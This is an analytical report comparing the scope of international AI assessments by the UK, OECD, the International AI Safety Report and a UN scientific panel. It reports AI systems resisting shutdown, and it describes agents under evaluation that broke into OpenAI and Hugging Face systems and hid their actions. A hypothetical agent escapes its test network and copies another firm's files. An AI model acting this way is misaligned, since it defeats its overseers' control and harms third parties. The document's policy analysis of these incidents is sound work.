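| Human rights, information and democracy | Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries within a year |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI models perform well in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages |
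| Governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

Most findings in the report are a sentence or two long, followed by references. A diplomat can learn from it that a problem exists and where to read more, but it seldom assesses the evidence at length, whereas the International AI Safety Report does.

General-purpose AI is the report's "main topic", and narrow AI appears mostly as a source of benefits. The panel attributes measurable gains in health, science, education and farming to "purpose-built, task-specific AI", and considers such systems easier to govern where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a diagnostic tool fits existing medical rules, whereas a chatbot may give medical advice that nobody approved it to give. Unlike the UK's 2023 discussion paper, the panel's report includes narrow systems,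 but it says much less about the harm they do.

The panel treats AI's opportunities as dependent on the design of the system and the services around it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, which saved patients from blindness because a network of clinics was already there to treat them. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems than those without AI, but did worse on a later test. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results. Because the panel covers opportunities as well as risks, a minister can see how the change in design affected both, whereas an assessment confined to risks would have reported only the harm.

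### The dispute over the definition of AI

The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that, "broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Like the OECD, it adds that they infer from inputs how to generate outputs. It then says that learning from experience, in the form of data, unifies current AI.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this leaves out the people who build AI. He compares four official definitions:

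1. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy.
2. In 2023 the OECD removed both references to human decisions.
3. In 2024 the EU's AI Act restored the idea that autonomy is a matter of design.
4. In 2026 the UN panel took it out again, and no longer mentioned objectives at all.

Salvaggio expects the omission to spread into the policies that rely on the report. If a law describes a chatbot as something that learns and acts, a company may find it easier to blame the chatbot for a harmful answer. Joanna Bryson raised a similar concern with the Advisory Body two years earlier.

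Salvaggio is right about the wording, but the panel writes plenty about developers in the rest of the report. It notes that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and therefore often make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio praises a passage that blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". A short definition could allow for the implicit objectives that the OECD had in mind and still make clear that people design, train and sell the system.

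Salvaggio also connects the definition to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which Salvaggio thinks gives companies free advertising by making their products sound powerful. The link to Bengio is speculative, because forty people share responsibility for the text and the report doesn't show who drafted the definition.

Because the panel's definition emphasizes learning, a strict reading would exclude the chess computer Deep Blue, which the OECD counts as AI, and any newer software that follows rules and does not learn. The panel probably did not intend this, since it mentions earlier, rule-based approaches as part of AI's history and qualifies its definition with "broadly speaking".

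Salvaggio also complains that the case studies use language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. This fairly describes much of the report, though the chatbot tutors in Türkiye are an exception. Some of the harms, such as mass surveillance and social media feeds that amplify anger, also do not require language models.

### Catastrophic harm, rights, culture and children

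The panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its examples are novices who use AI for attacks and AI agents that people cannot reliably control. It also reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Loss of control is the first of the panel's nine points about AI agents, and later appears in a list of alignment risks with bias, deception and flattery. It has no section of its own, whereas the 2026 safety report devotes eight pages to it.

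Press coverage gave catastrophe more prominence than the report did. Le Poidevin's Reuters article began with the warning that nothing guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is close to a statement by Bengio that Xinhua quotes from the press release. The report's own sentence about guarantees makes the narrower claim that AI agents are not guaranteed to follow their instructions.

Rights, culture and children receive more space between them than catastrophic harm does. Some of the evidence is specific:

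- Children. In 11 countries of the Global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.
- Mental health. At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. Studies have found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and families have brought lawsuits over suicides.
- Language. Translation software has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. It also told patients that they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics.
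- Politics. In a study of 37 countries, language models gave more favourable ratings to those where the state controls the media more tightly.

A wide scope can include harms such as the mistranslations, which could kill a patient. They would be hard to fit into a report on emerging risks because they involve no frontier capability and no malicious user. The panel estimates that over 1,000 languages already have enough data and digital infrastructure for developers to include them properly.

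### The subjects that the safety report dropped

The preliminary report is a first test of whether the UN panel would take up the six subjects that Bengio's team dropped in 2026:

| Subject | Pages in the 2025 safety report | Coverage by the UN panel in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 | Short passages on discrimination, and a box on languages |
| Environment | 11 | One paragraph and an entry in a list of evidence gaps |
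| Privacy | 5 | Short passages on surveillance and on what people tell AI companions |
| Copyright | 5 | Two passing mentions |
| Global divide in AI research | 4 | Detailed, with figures for models and computing power by country |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 | Detailed on concentration, with little on what happens if a supplier fails |

The panel is strongest on the last two. For example, it reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

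The United Nations panel lists energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste as environmental concerns, and says the damage falls disproportionately on the Global South. It gives no figures for AI's energy or water use, explaining that there are no standard ways to measure them. A government would still learn more about AI's environmental effects from the eleven pages of 2025.

Copyright has almost disappeared as a topic. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* mentions it twice, once about legal clarity for companies that want to train models and once in a question about how existing law should adapt. The panel also did not name copyright, bias or privacy among the subjects it planned for later briefs. These gaps may close, since the report is preliminary. According to the report's web page, the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in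 New York in May 2027. By then, the International AI Safety Report's last full treatment of these subjects will be more than two years old.

The panel also relies on the 2026 safety report, citing it on alignment and on the "evidence dilemma", a term it borrows from Bengio's team. On these frontier risks, the panel therefore partly repeats the safety report's assessment and does not provide an independent check on it.

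### The first thematic brief

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said it planned briefs on pressing issues as they arose, such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026 and was about loss of control, which had not been among the July examples.

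The brief concerns an incident between May and July in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on both companies' disclosures and on an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The panel concludes that as AI becomes more capable, misaligned systems can become better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen, but it argues that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

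In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, the panel uses "loss of control" for any case in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The 2025 safety report used a narrower definition, which also required that there be no clear way to regain control. If, for one afternoon, operators could not reliably stop an agent, the case would meet the UN definition but not the 2025 one. The wider definition is closer to events that have already happened, which makes loss of control easier to study, but it also means that the term need not refer to a catastrophe when it appears in a UN document.

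The incident was a good subject for a brief because it was recent, offered evidence from outside a laboratory, and crossed from one company's systems into another's. The panel observes that no single company or country sees enough such failures to recognise every pattern, which is a reason for an international body to collect them. The panel's rules allow quick briefs for this kind of event. World leaders were also gathering in New York that week, so the brief had an audience.

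The choice still had a drawback, because responding to issues "as they arise" favours sudden events over gradual problems, much as relying on news reports does in the OECD's incident monitor. AI's water use and bias in translation software were already doing harm, but nothing happened with either in the summer of 2026 that would have put it on the agenda. The panel's website has only one brief so far, which is too little to show a lasting preference. If the next few are also about frontier risks, the panel's broad mandate will matter less in practice.

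The brief also comes close to the limits of that mandate by suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Two days after publication, Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. An accident at a private company is plainly civilian, but governments that discuss it as a security problem will soon want to know about the AI agents their own armed forces use, which the panel is not allowed to assess.

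### Misalignment or negligence

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, published on 6 October 2026, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson question why the panel chose this incident first and why it treated the incident as a problem of AI agents. They see it as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight at a company that happened to involve agents. They argue that a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules will take harmful shortcuts, so the system in this incident did what its makers had built it to do.

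Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a mind. They find that the panel does not keep to this elsewhere, for instance when it writes that agents "willingly" accepted the risk of getting no reward. They add that legal liability already gives governments a reason to act, even without appeal to a catastrophe whose likelihood scientists dispute.

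In its press release, the panel acknowledges the simpler explanation, saying the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", but it calls the agents' goals the graver concern. Both explanations can be true, since a company can neglect its security and also train agents that pursue the wrong aims. They lead to different remedies, because a court can make a negligent company pay, but better security may fail if agents learn to plan around it.

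On liability, the brief notes that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm or decide what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one firm to cover. The same difficulties arise with oil spills and nuclear accidents, and countries have liability laws for those anyway. Tucker and colleagues have a strong case that the panel should have given liability more space. Their case against studying misalignment is weaker, because engineers would not learn from a damages award how to prevent similar harm.

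### Funding ties

Four days after the brief came out, the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation of the panel's independence, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). It reported that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the newspaper exposed these ties.

The report is serious because the panel's authority rests mainly on its independence, and the panel had just assessed an incident at OpenAI. But acknowledging a conflict does not amount to admitting that it changed a finding. The UN said in the press release for the brief that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. This protects members from influence by UN officials but does not address the members' own interests.

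It is also hard to tell from the text which way a donor's influence would push. The panel presented the incident as a grave warning, whereas a reader might expect friends of OpenAI's funders to play it down. But Salvaggio's argument about advertising implies that such a warning can suit the industry too, and Tucker and colleagues think that blaming the agents spares the company. If both alarm and reassurance can count as evidence of bias, the brief's tone can't show whether donors influenced it.

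The preliminary report names four donors to the panel: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The list does not show who funds the members' research at their own universities and institutes. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose such interests, but it does not require the UN to publish those disclosures, although it does require the UN to publish donations to the panel.

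## The boundaries compared on the same test cases

Some bodies limited their assessments by type of AI and others by type of harm, so their contents pages are hard to compare directly. The table below applies the six scope choices to eight documents.

Three of the choices have no yes-or-no answer, so one example represents each: narrow AI for the choice of systems, bias for the choice of harms, and harm that may be several years away for the time span. "Excluded by rule" means that the document itself states the limit. For the OECD's report on future risks, "not mentioned" means that none of its thirty priorities is about the subject.

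| Document | Narrow AI | Bias | Harm several years away | Benefits | Armed forces' use of AI | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Summit introduction, September 2023 | Included if dangerous | Excluded by rule | Included | Treated briefly | Not mentioned | Included |
| UK discussion paper, October 2023 | Excluded by rule | Included | Included | Treated briefly | Not mentioned | Treated briefly |
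| OECD incident definitions, May 2024 | Included | Included | Included | Treated briefly | Not mentioned | Treated briefly |
| International AI Safety Report, May 2024 and January 2025 | Excluded by rule | Included | Included | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule |
| Governing AI for Humanity, September 2024 | Included | Included | Treated briefly | Included | Included | Included |
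| OECD report on future risks, November 2024 | Included | Treated briefly | Included | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Included | Treated briefly | Not mentioned | Excluded by rule |
| UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | Included | Treated briefly | Treated briefly | Included | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule |

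Some of these entries are debatable. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* explicitly excludes autonomous weapons from its scope. The 2026 edition's statement of scope and introduction contain no such exclusion and do not mention armed forces. Bengio and colleagues may have thought the exclusion too obvious to repeat, but readers cannot tell that from the 2026 edition alone.

The last column also simplifies the UN panel's position. The panel may not prescribe policy, but the United Nations report states that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that AI for neglected languages needs proactive investment. It suggests a UN-based platform as a promising place for governments and AI developers to talk.

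### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a retailer trains a small program on its own past hiring decisions, and the program ranks women below equally qualified men. The program only ranks applicants, so it is narrow AI.

The OECD includes this case under harm (c), which covers violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental and labour rights. The scope of "applicable law" is uncertain because countries differ on what counts as illegal discrimination. Unless it also violates human rights, the same program could be an incident in one country and not in another. The OECD's report on future risks also includes the case, under misaligned objectives.

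The hiring case fits two of the vulnerabilities listed in Box 4 of the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity*: lost opportunities for individuals, such as jobs, and unfair treatment of groups. The report's expert survey also includes biased AI in hiring as an example of discrimination. The UN scientific panel's report covers the case only briefly. It has a short passage on the right to non-discrimination and cites a study of hiring algorithms, but its main topic is general-purpose AI.

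The UK government kept both bias and low-risk narrow systems off the summit's agenda, so the retailer's program is excluded for both reasons. In the Summit introduction, the government wrote that it was also important to consider the risks of AI "in use cases", which it sometimes called narrow AI systems. It probably meant dangerous tools, because the explanation that follows is about how narrow the riskiest future systems might be, although ranking job applicants is plainly a use case too. The UK discussion paper covers bias in recruitment, but only where frontier AI causes it.

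The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* excludes the program because it is narrow AI. The report leaves "such topics" to other forums. The phrase most likely refers to military uses, but it could also refer to the biased hiring, car crashes and bad medical advice mentioned just before it. In that case, the report leaves most of the harm from narrow AI to other forums without saying which ones.

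The International AI Safety Report 2026 excludes both this type of system and this type of harm, so rebuilding the program on a leading language model would still leave its bias outside the report's scope.

### A protein-design tool

A university laboratory releases a program that designs proteins with chosen functions. Most users want new medicines, but a terrorist could use it to help develop a weapon.

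This is the only case in which the UK's Summit introduction is more inclusive of narrow AI than the International AI Safety Report. The introduction includes "specific narrow AI" with potentially dangerous capabilities, and its diagram gives models for bioengineering as an example. It does not explain who would decide that a capability is dangerous, or how. The UK discussion paper's scope rule excludes such tools, but the paper still discusses them.

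The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts a system as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of "sufficiently distinct" tasks, even if the system works only in structural biology. The report includes AlphaFold 3 on this basis. It does not explain how distinct the tasks must be, so a program that designs enzymes, antibodies and toxins might be doing three tasks or one.

The 2026 edition makes this harder to settle. Bengio and colleagues list "predictors of diverse classes of biomolecular structures" among the types of general-purpose AI, which excludes a program that handles only proteins. But they explain the category by pointing out that people can adapt models trained to predict protein structure to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. By that reasoning, many protein-only programs count as general-purpose AI, possibly including the university's.

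The OECD's definitions don't require classifying risks by type. Misuse counts as use, and a program that could plausibly help someone kill people is a serious hazard. But it is unclear whether the program is a hazard as soon as it exists, because the OECD writes that hazards are "not simply AI models in general" but also elements of their design, training and operating context. This could mean that a model can be a hazard by itself, or that something about its design or setting must also be dangerous.

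The UN documents differ on whether it matters who uses the program. Box 4 of *Governing AI for Humanity* lists AI's interaction with biological systems as a risk to people's safety, whoever uses it. The UN panel excludes biological risks "to the extent that they concern military domain", so it covers the program as a tool for terrorists but not for armies. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows who will use the program when the university puts it online. The panel also lists the biological risk among its evidence gaps, because studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

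None of the ten risks in the OECD's report on the future is about biological weapons.

### A data centre's water use

A company builds a data centre in a dry region to train and run AI models. The data centre draws its cooling water from the same supply as nearby farms.

*Governing AI for Humanity* has the clearest clause, because Box 4 lists excessive consumption of energy, water and materials. It gives no figure for "excessive", so a government and a technology company could agree with the report and still disagree about this data centre. The UN panel also lists water among AI's environmental effects.

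The January 2025 International AI Safety Report had a section on the environment, but it covered only general-purpose AI. This creates a practical problem when a data centre runs chatbots for one customer and fraud detection for another, because only the water used for the chatbots would be in scope. A footnote in the February 2026 report put environmental impacts outside its narrower focus.

The case seems to qualify under the OECD's definition, because the definition includes harm to the environment and training a model counts as developing an AI system. However, the paper's examples of environmental damage are soil contamination, air pollution and water pollution, and emptying a well is none of these. The farmers could still point to lost crops, which are harm to property, and the definition covers harm that AI causes indirectly. The OECD's monitor has labelled a similar story about data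 centres and farmland as an incident.

The UK government's Summit introduction defines AI safety broadly enough to cover a farmer's financial losses, but the agenda was limited to misuse and loss of control, so it did not include water use. The government also did not list water use among the subjects it left to other forums. The UK discussion paper does not mention AI's water use, and the OECD's ten future risks do not include the environment.

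### An autonomous weapon

An army buys a drone that recognises targets and attacks them without a person's approval.

The Advisory Body clearly covers autonomous weapons in Box 3 of *Governing AI for Humanity*, although it is unclear exactly which ones it would prohibit. It opposes automating "kill decisions" and also wants a red line against AI that selects and engages targets autonomously. A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles selects and engages targets without necessarily deciding to kill anyone. The Advisory Body does not explain whether its red line would forbid such a system.

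The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* explicitly excludes lethal autonomous weapons. Whether the 2026 edition covers them has to be inferred from its general rule on systems. Bengio and colleagues count robotics and navigation models as a type of general-purpose AI, so a drone that relies on such a model would satisfy the rule, but one with a simple target-recognition program would not. Even the drone that satisfies the rule would not fit well in any section of the report, because the closest group is malicious use and an army that follows its orders is not obviously malicious.

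The UN panel excludes both military AI and autonomous weapons, but the two exclusions do not fully overlap. The General Assembly's resolution limits the panel only to the non-military domain, so it would allow the panel to study the drone if a police force bought it. But the panel's report says it does not address autonomous weapons, and it makes no exception for the police.

The OECD's definitions contain no exception for armed forces or lawful violence. Under a literal reading, if the drone wounds an enemy soldier, that is an AI incident even though the drone worked as intended, because the injury resulted from the use of an AI system. The OECD probably did not mean this, and it lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents to address, so a defence ministry could leave out its own weapons.

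The UK Summit introduction is unclear about whether misuse of AI includes misuse by states. It first refers to misuse by "a bad actor", which could be a state, but later to misuse by "non-state actors". A terrorist's drone might therefore have been on the agenda, but an army's probably was not.

### An agent that leaves its test environment

A company tests an AI agent on a closed network. The agent finds a flaw, reaches the internet and copies files from another firm's server before engineers shut it down an hour later. This test case is a smaller version of what happened at OpenAI in 2026.

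Loss of control was a central case for the UK government. It was half of the summit's focus and has a section in the discussion paper. The UN panel also covers loss of control, and its first thematic brief is about a real example.

The International AI Safety Report covers the subject but would not call this event a loss of control. Both the 2025 and 2026 editions use that term only when people have no clear path to regaining control, and the engineers regained it within an hour. The other headings do not fit either. The report puts cyberattacks under malicious use, but no malicious person was involved in this one. The 2026 section on reliability is closer because it covers agents that cause harm before anyone can intervene, but the agent's skill at breaking in is not really a failure of reliability. Bengio and colleagues would most likely treat the event as evidence about how a future loss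 of control might begin.

The OECD's definitions count harm during development, so the agent need not be on the market. The event is an incident if the other firm suffered harm, such as the financial loss of paying experts to check its servers. If the firm suffered no harm, the event is a near miss and therefore a hazard. The OECD's report on future risks would cover the agent as a case of misaligned objectives.

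Box 4 of *Governing AI for Humanity* has no entry for loss of control, but the report's survey of experts did ask about it. According to a footnote, the survey's list of risks was based on an earlier version of Box 4. The Advisory Body also proposed that governments share information about AI incidents, but only those that had stretched or exceeded a state agency's ability to respond, which would exclude a case where a company's own engineers stopped an AI agent in an hour.

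### What decides the answers

Limiting a report to one type of AI does little to narrow the types of harm it covers. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covers only general-purpose AI but still has thirteen sections on risks. One is on bias, so someone who reads only the contents page could wrongly conclude that the retailer's hiring program is in scope.

A scope that starts from harm, or from the people who could suffer it, includes ordinary software without a special rule. Of the eight, only the OECD's incident definitions could cover all five cases. *Governing AI for Humanity* clearly covers four and mentions the fifth in its survey.

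This breadth makes the UN and OECD wording harder to apply, because it relies on vague words such as "excessive" and "plausible", and two reasonable officials may disagree about what they cover. The International AI Safety Report's scope depends on whether a system is general-purpose, which is at least partly a technical question. The OECD's definitions also don't rank cases. The biased program and the escaped agent may both be incidents, and nothing in the definitions shows which one a minister should deal with first.

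The escaped agent is the only case that every document covers in some way. The autonomous weapon gets the least coverage, and only *Governing AI for Humanity* deals with it directly, in one page.

### Bias handed from the UK to the OECD

A subject that one body leaves to another forum is covered only if that forum takes it up. Bias is a good test of whether this happens, because the UK government explicitly left it to others in September 2023 and the OECD's later work is public.

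In its Summit introduction, the UK government mentions work on "other risks and harms" at four forums, including the OECD. In the next paragraph, it leaves misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing processes, without asking the OECD or anyone else to take responsibility for bias.

The OECD was already working on incident reporting through an expert group it had set up in January 2023. The UK stayed involved to some extent, as the acknowledgements in the definitions paper list two contributors for the UK.

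That paper came out eight months after the Summit introduction. Its explanation of harm (c) names disinformation, another subject the UK had handed over. The explanation does not name discrimination, which is covered only because it violates people's rights. The paper does not mention mass automation, although the OECD studies AI's effects on jobs in other work.

By March 2025, bias was more firmly in scope. Perset and colleagues begin their reporting framework by listing discrimination first among the AI risks that already cause harm. The Global Partnership on AI approved the framework for release in December 2024. The UK had listed the partnership as a separate process, so two of the four forums it named contributed to the same document.

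The OECD therefore addresses bias only in part. An international definition now covers the case of the woman whom the retailer's program rejected, and someone could report it using the OECD's format. None of the format's seven mandatory fields is specifically for recording which group of people the system harmed, although the description in a report of discrimination would probably mention it.

The framework is also limited by design, and Perset and colleagues write that it gives developers, users and policymakers no specific guidelines on preventing or correcting harm. Neither OECD paper reviews how common biased hiring software is, how much it harms the people it rejects, or which remedies work. The UK government had written that existing processes were the best way to "address" such risks. Recording cases can help address them, but the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives regulators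 a better assessment of the evidence, at least for general-purpose AI.

Autonomous weapons are a worse example of the same problem. The 2025 report left them to other forums, which it did not name, and two later documents, the 2026 edition and the UN panel's report, do not cover them either. States may well discuss these weapons in disarmament talks, but such talks do not necessarily produce an independent review of the evidence.

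### Gaps and overlaps

Very few subjects fall outside all eight documents. More often, several bodies mention a harm and none examines it closely.

The largest such gap is in the coverage of harm from narrow AI. The OECD can record the retailer's program, the Advisory Body lists the people it may hurt, and the UN panel has a few sentences on discrimination. None of the eight documents contains a detailed review of bias in ordinary software for hiring, lending or welfare. The International AI Safety Report has the right format for one, but it excludes those systems.

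Military use of AI is a different kind of gap because the rules exclude it. The UN panel could not cover it without a new decision by the General Assembly. The exclusion applies to any military use of chatbots as well as to weapons.

A smaller gap concerns the people who label training data and remove disturbing material. The Advisory Body mentions, in a box about economic opportunities, that they need decent working conditions. The UN panel includes data annotation in a supply chain whose effects need further investigation. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes data workers when it explains how companies build models, but none of its thirteen risk sections is about them. The OECD could record an incident if an employer broke labour law while developing a model, but badly paid legal work would be harder to classify as one.

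The documents overlap mostly on frontier risks. The UK discussion paper, all three editions of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel cover loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Several also cover disinformation and persuasion.

Some of this repetition is useful because the evidence changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on cyberattacks for their February report in December 2025. By July 2026 the UN panel could report that AI had helped Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fix 423 security flaws in a single month, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

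The two reports also complement each other on persuasion. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. The panel adds that false claims proved as persuasive as true ones, and that developers can raise a model's persuasiveness by up to 51% through further training. Persuasiveness therefore depends partly on how companies design their models.

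At least five of the panel's forty members also worked on the 2025 or 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Their experience probably improves the panel's work, but the overlap makes agreement between the two bodies weaker confirmation than it might seem.

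## Whose priorities the boundaries reflected

Many of the same people and governments worked on these documents, yet the documents differ in scope. Five explanations are worth testing:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's political aims | Scope follows what the host government wants, and changes when its aims change | One government backs very different scopes at the same time |
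| The interests of AI companies | The more say companies have, the less a document covers harm from their current products | Scope doesn't vary with company involvement, or companies fight the focus |
| The mix of countries and experts | A wider membership brings in access, development and discrimination | The scope changes while the membership stays much the same |
| Division of labour between institutions | Each body leaves out what another one covers | Bodies leave out subjects that nobody else takes up |
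| The state of the evidence | Coverage depends on how much researchers know | Bodies leave out well-documented harms and include disputed ones |

Eight documents are too few to separate five causes statistically. The overlaps in people and staff help a little, because people who worked on two documents cannot by themselves explain why those documents differ.

### Shared people and secretariats

Mandates seem to have influenced scope more than any one person did. Yoshua Bengio reviewed the UK's 2023 discussion paper, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. All three cover loss of control, but the first two exclude narrow AI by rule, while the UN panel includes it, along with AI's benefits. Their instructions differed in a similar way. The countries at Bletchley asked for a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, while the UN General Assembly asked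 for one on opportunities, risks and impacts.

The comparison is imperfect because Bengio did not have the same authority in each case. He was one of eight reviewers of the UK paper and is one of forty members of the UN panel, but he had the final say on the safety report. Even the safety report's scope narrowed in 2026, while he was still its chair.

Other people also worked on documents with different scopes. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, reviewed the UK paper and advised on all three editions of the safety report. Stuart Russell also advised on all three while co-chairing the OECD expert group that gave benefits and risks equal space. Amandeep Gill, whose UN office ran the Pulse Check survey, sat on the safety report's advisory panel for the first two editions and now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

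The safety report's staff also changed less than its scope. Three officials from the UK's AI institute and two people from Mila, the research institute in Quebec, served in the secretariat for both the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the narrower 2026 edition. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, the lead writer and scientific lead of the 2025 edition, advised Bengio while he planned the 2026 edition.

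UK sponsorship alone therefore cannot explain the narrowing, though the UK's aims may have changed. In February 2025, the month planning began, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A government more concerned with security might have preferred an edition without chapters on bias and the environment, but no published record shows that it asked for one. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that the team narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation", but he doesn't say whom they consulted or what those people wanted.

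### What British officials wanted

There is much better evidence of political influence on the Bletchley summit. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) describes a draft of the summit's declaration dated 16 October, two weeks before the meeting, and connects the summit to Sunak's wish to put the UK at the forefront of AI governance.

In the draft, misuse and loss of control are the "most significant" frontier risks, and AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence". In the final declaration, these risks are only "substantial" and the phrase about AI seeking influence is gone, although the warning of catastrophic harm remains. Other countries could apparently change the framing the UK proposed, though it is not public which of them asked for these changes.

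Like the UK, the European Commission wanted a focus on frontier AI. According to Milligan and Deutsch, it was pushing for international collaboration on frontier AI safety and wanted any agreement to fit the EU's own AI legislation.

A week after the summit, two of its organisers explained the choice to MPs (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative, expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, and said nobody could predict what these models would be able to do. He also said that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious, and that countries still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues. Emran Mian, a senior official, acknowledged directly that the UK had set "a lot of the tram lines" for later summits by hosting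 the first.

Diplomacy may have narrowed the agenda further. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, Clifford says the government thought an international conversation without China would not be credible, and that it expected the global part of any agreement to be "thin". In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank writes that the talks on cyberattacks seemed to be limited to criminals and other non-state actors, although officials in Washington worried a great deal about China. He thought it would have been incongruous to invite China and then argue with it. The same reasoning could explain why the summit barely discussed military AI, but that is an inference that neither Clifford nor Frank makes.

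Rivals could also accept the list of frontier risks. Clifford was struck that researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI wanted to discuss much the same risks as those in Western debates, including AI that copies itself and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He did not know whether they had taken the list from the West.

ITPro Today reported before the summit that Downing Street's and the White House's priorities were diverging. In a speech at the American embassy in London on the first day, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not "existential for him" when a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, so if a country's scope simply followed its industry's interests, Harris should have been keener than Sunak to talk about distant catastrophes.

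The UK's aims as sponsor explain what it put on its own agenda, but not everything it supported. The government left bias out of the summit's two main risks, but it worked on human rights in another forum. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes how the UK helped to build agreement on the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights.

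### What ministers wrote in the forewords

Each edition of the safety report opens with ministers' forewords, which show what the governments wanted readers to take from it.

In the May 2024 interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the British minister Michelle Donelan presents the project as a way to understand AI's "opportunities and risks", but the summary that follows says the report does not aim to assess the benefits comprehensively. Lee Jong-Ho, the minister from the Republic of Korea, names unintended bias and systems that exceed human control, and hopes for ways of reducing risk that suit both developed and developing countries. His foreword fits the report well, as it has sections on bias, loss of control and the global AI divide.

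The mismatch over benefits is larger in the January 2025 report. Peter Kyle of the UK and Clara Chappaz of France call AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and write about economic growth and better public services, but the rest of the report concentrates on risks.

In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the British minister Kanishka Narayan writes about trust, adoption and prosperity. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties safety to inclusion and calls for responsible openness of AI models, fair access to computing power and data, and international cooperation. The report has a section on models that anyone can download, but it has less on access, because Bengio and colleagues had dropped the section on the global research divide. They report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin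 America. But they don't examine in any depth what would close the gap.

Ministers from four countries thus used their forewords to praise benefits or access, which the reports themselves say little about. This mismatch is modest evidence that the writers were independent, since a team that took direction from ministers would have written more about growth. It also shows how much the original commission mattered. In 2023 the governments had asked for a report on capabilities and risks, and the writers largely kept to that. But forewords can't show what a government asked for in private, and ministers often write them with voters at home in mind.

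### What AI companies did

Company influence is documented in four areas: access to ministers, vocabulary, personal ties and the review of drafts.

In May 2023, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed joint action to make AI safe. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the three men had recently signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and that Sunak surprised them by asking why. He raised the subject himself, though the companies' warnings had clearly reached him.

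The companies had more leverage later that year. British officials asked for the weights of the leading models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request once it realised that it could test the models through a chat interface. TIME reports that officials concluded it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them. This affected how the UK tested AI, but TIME's account does not show that the companies used the same leverage to influence which harms the summit discussed.

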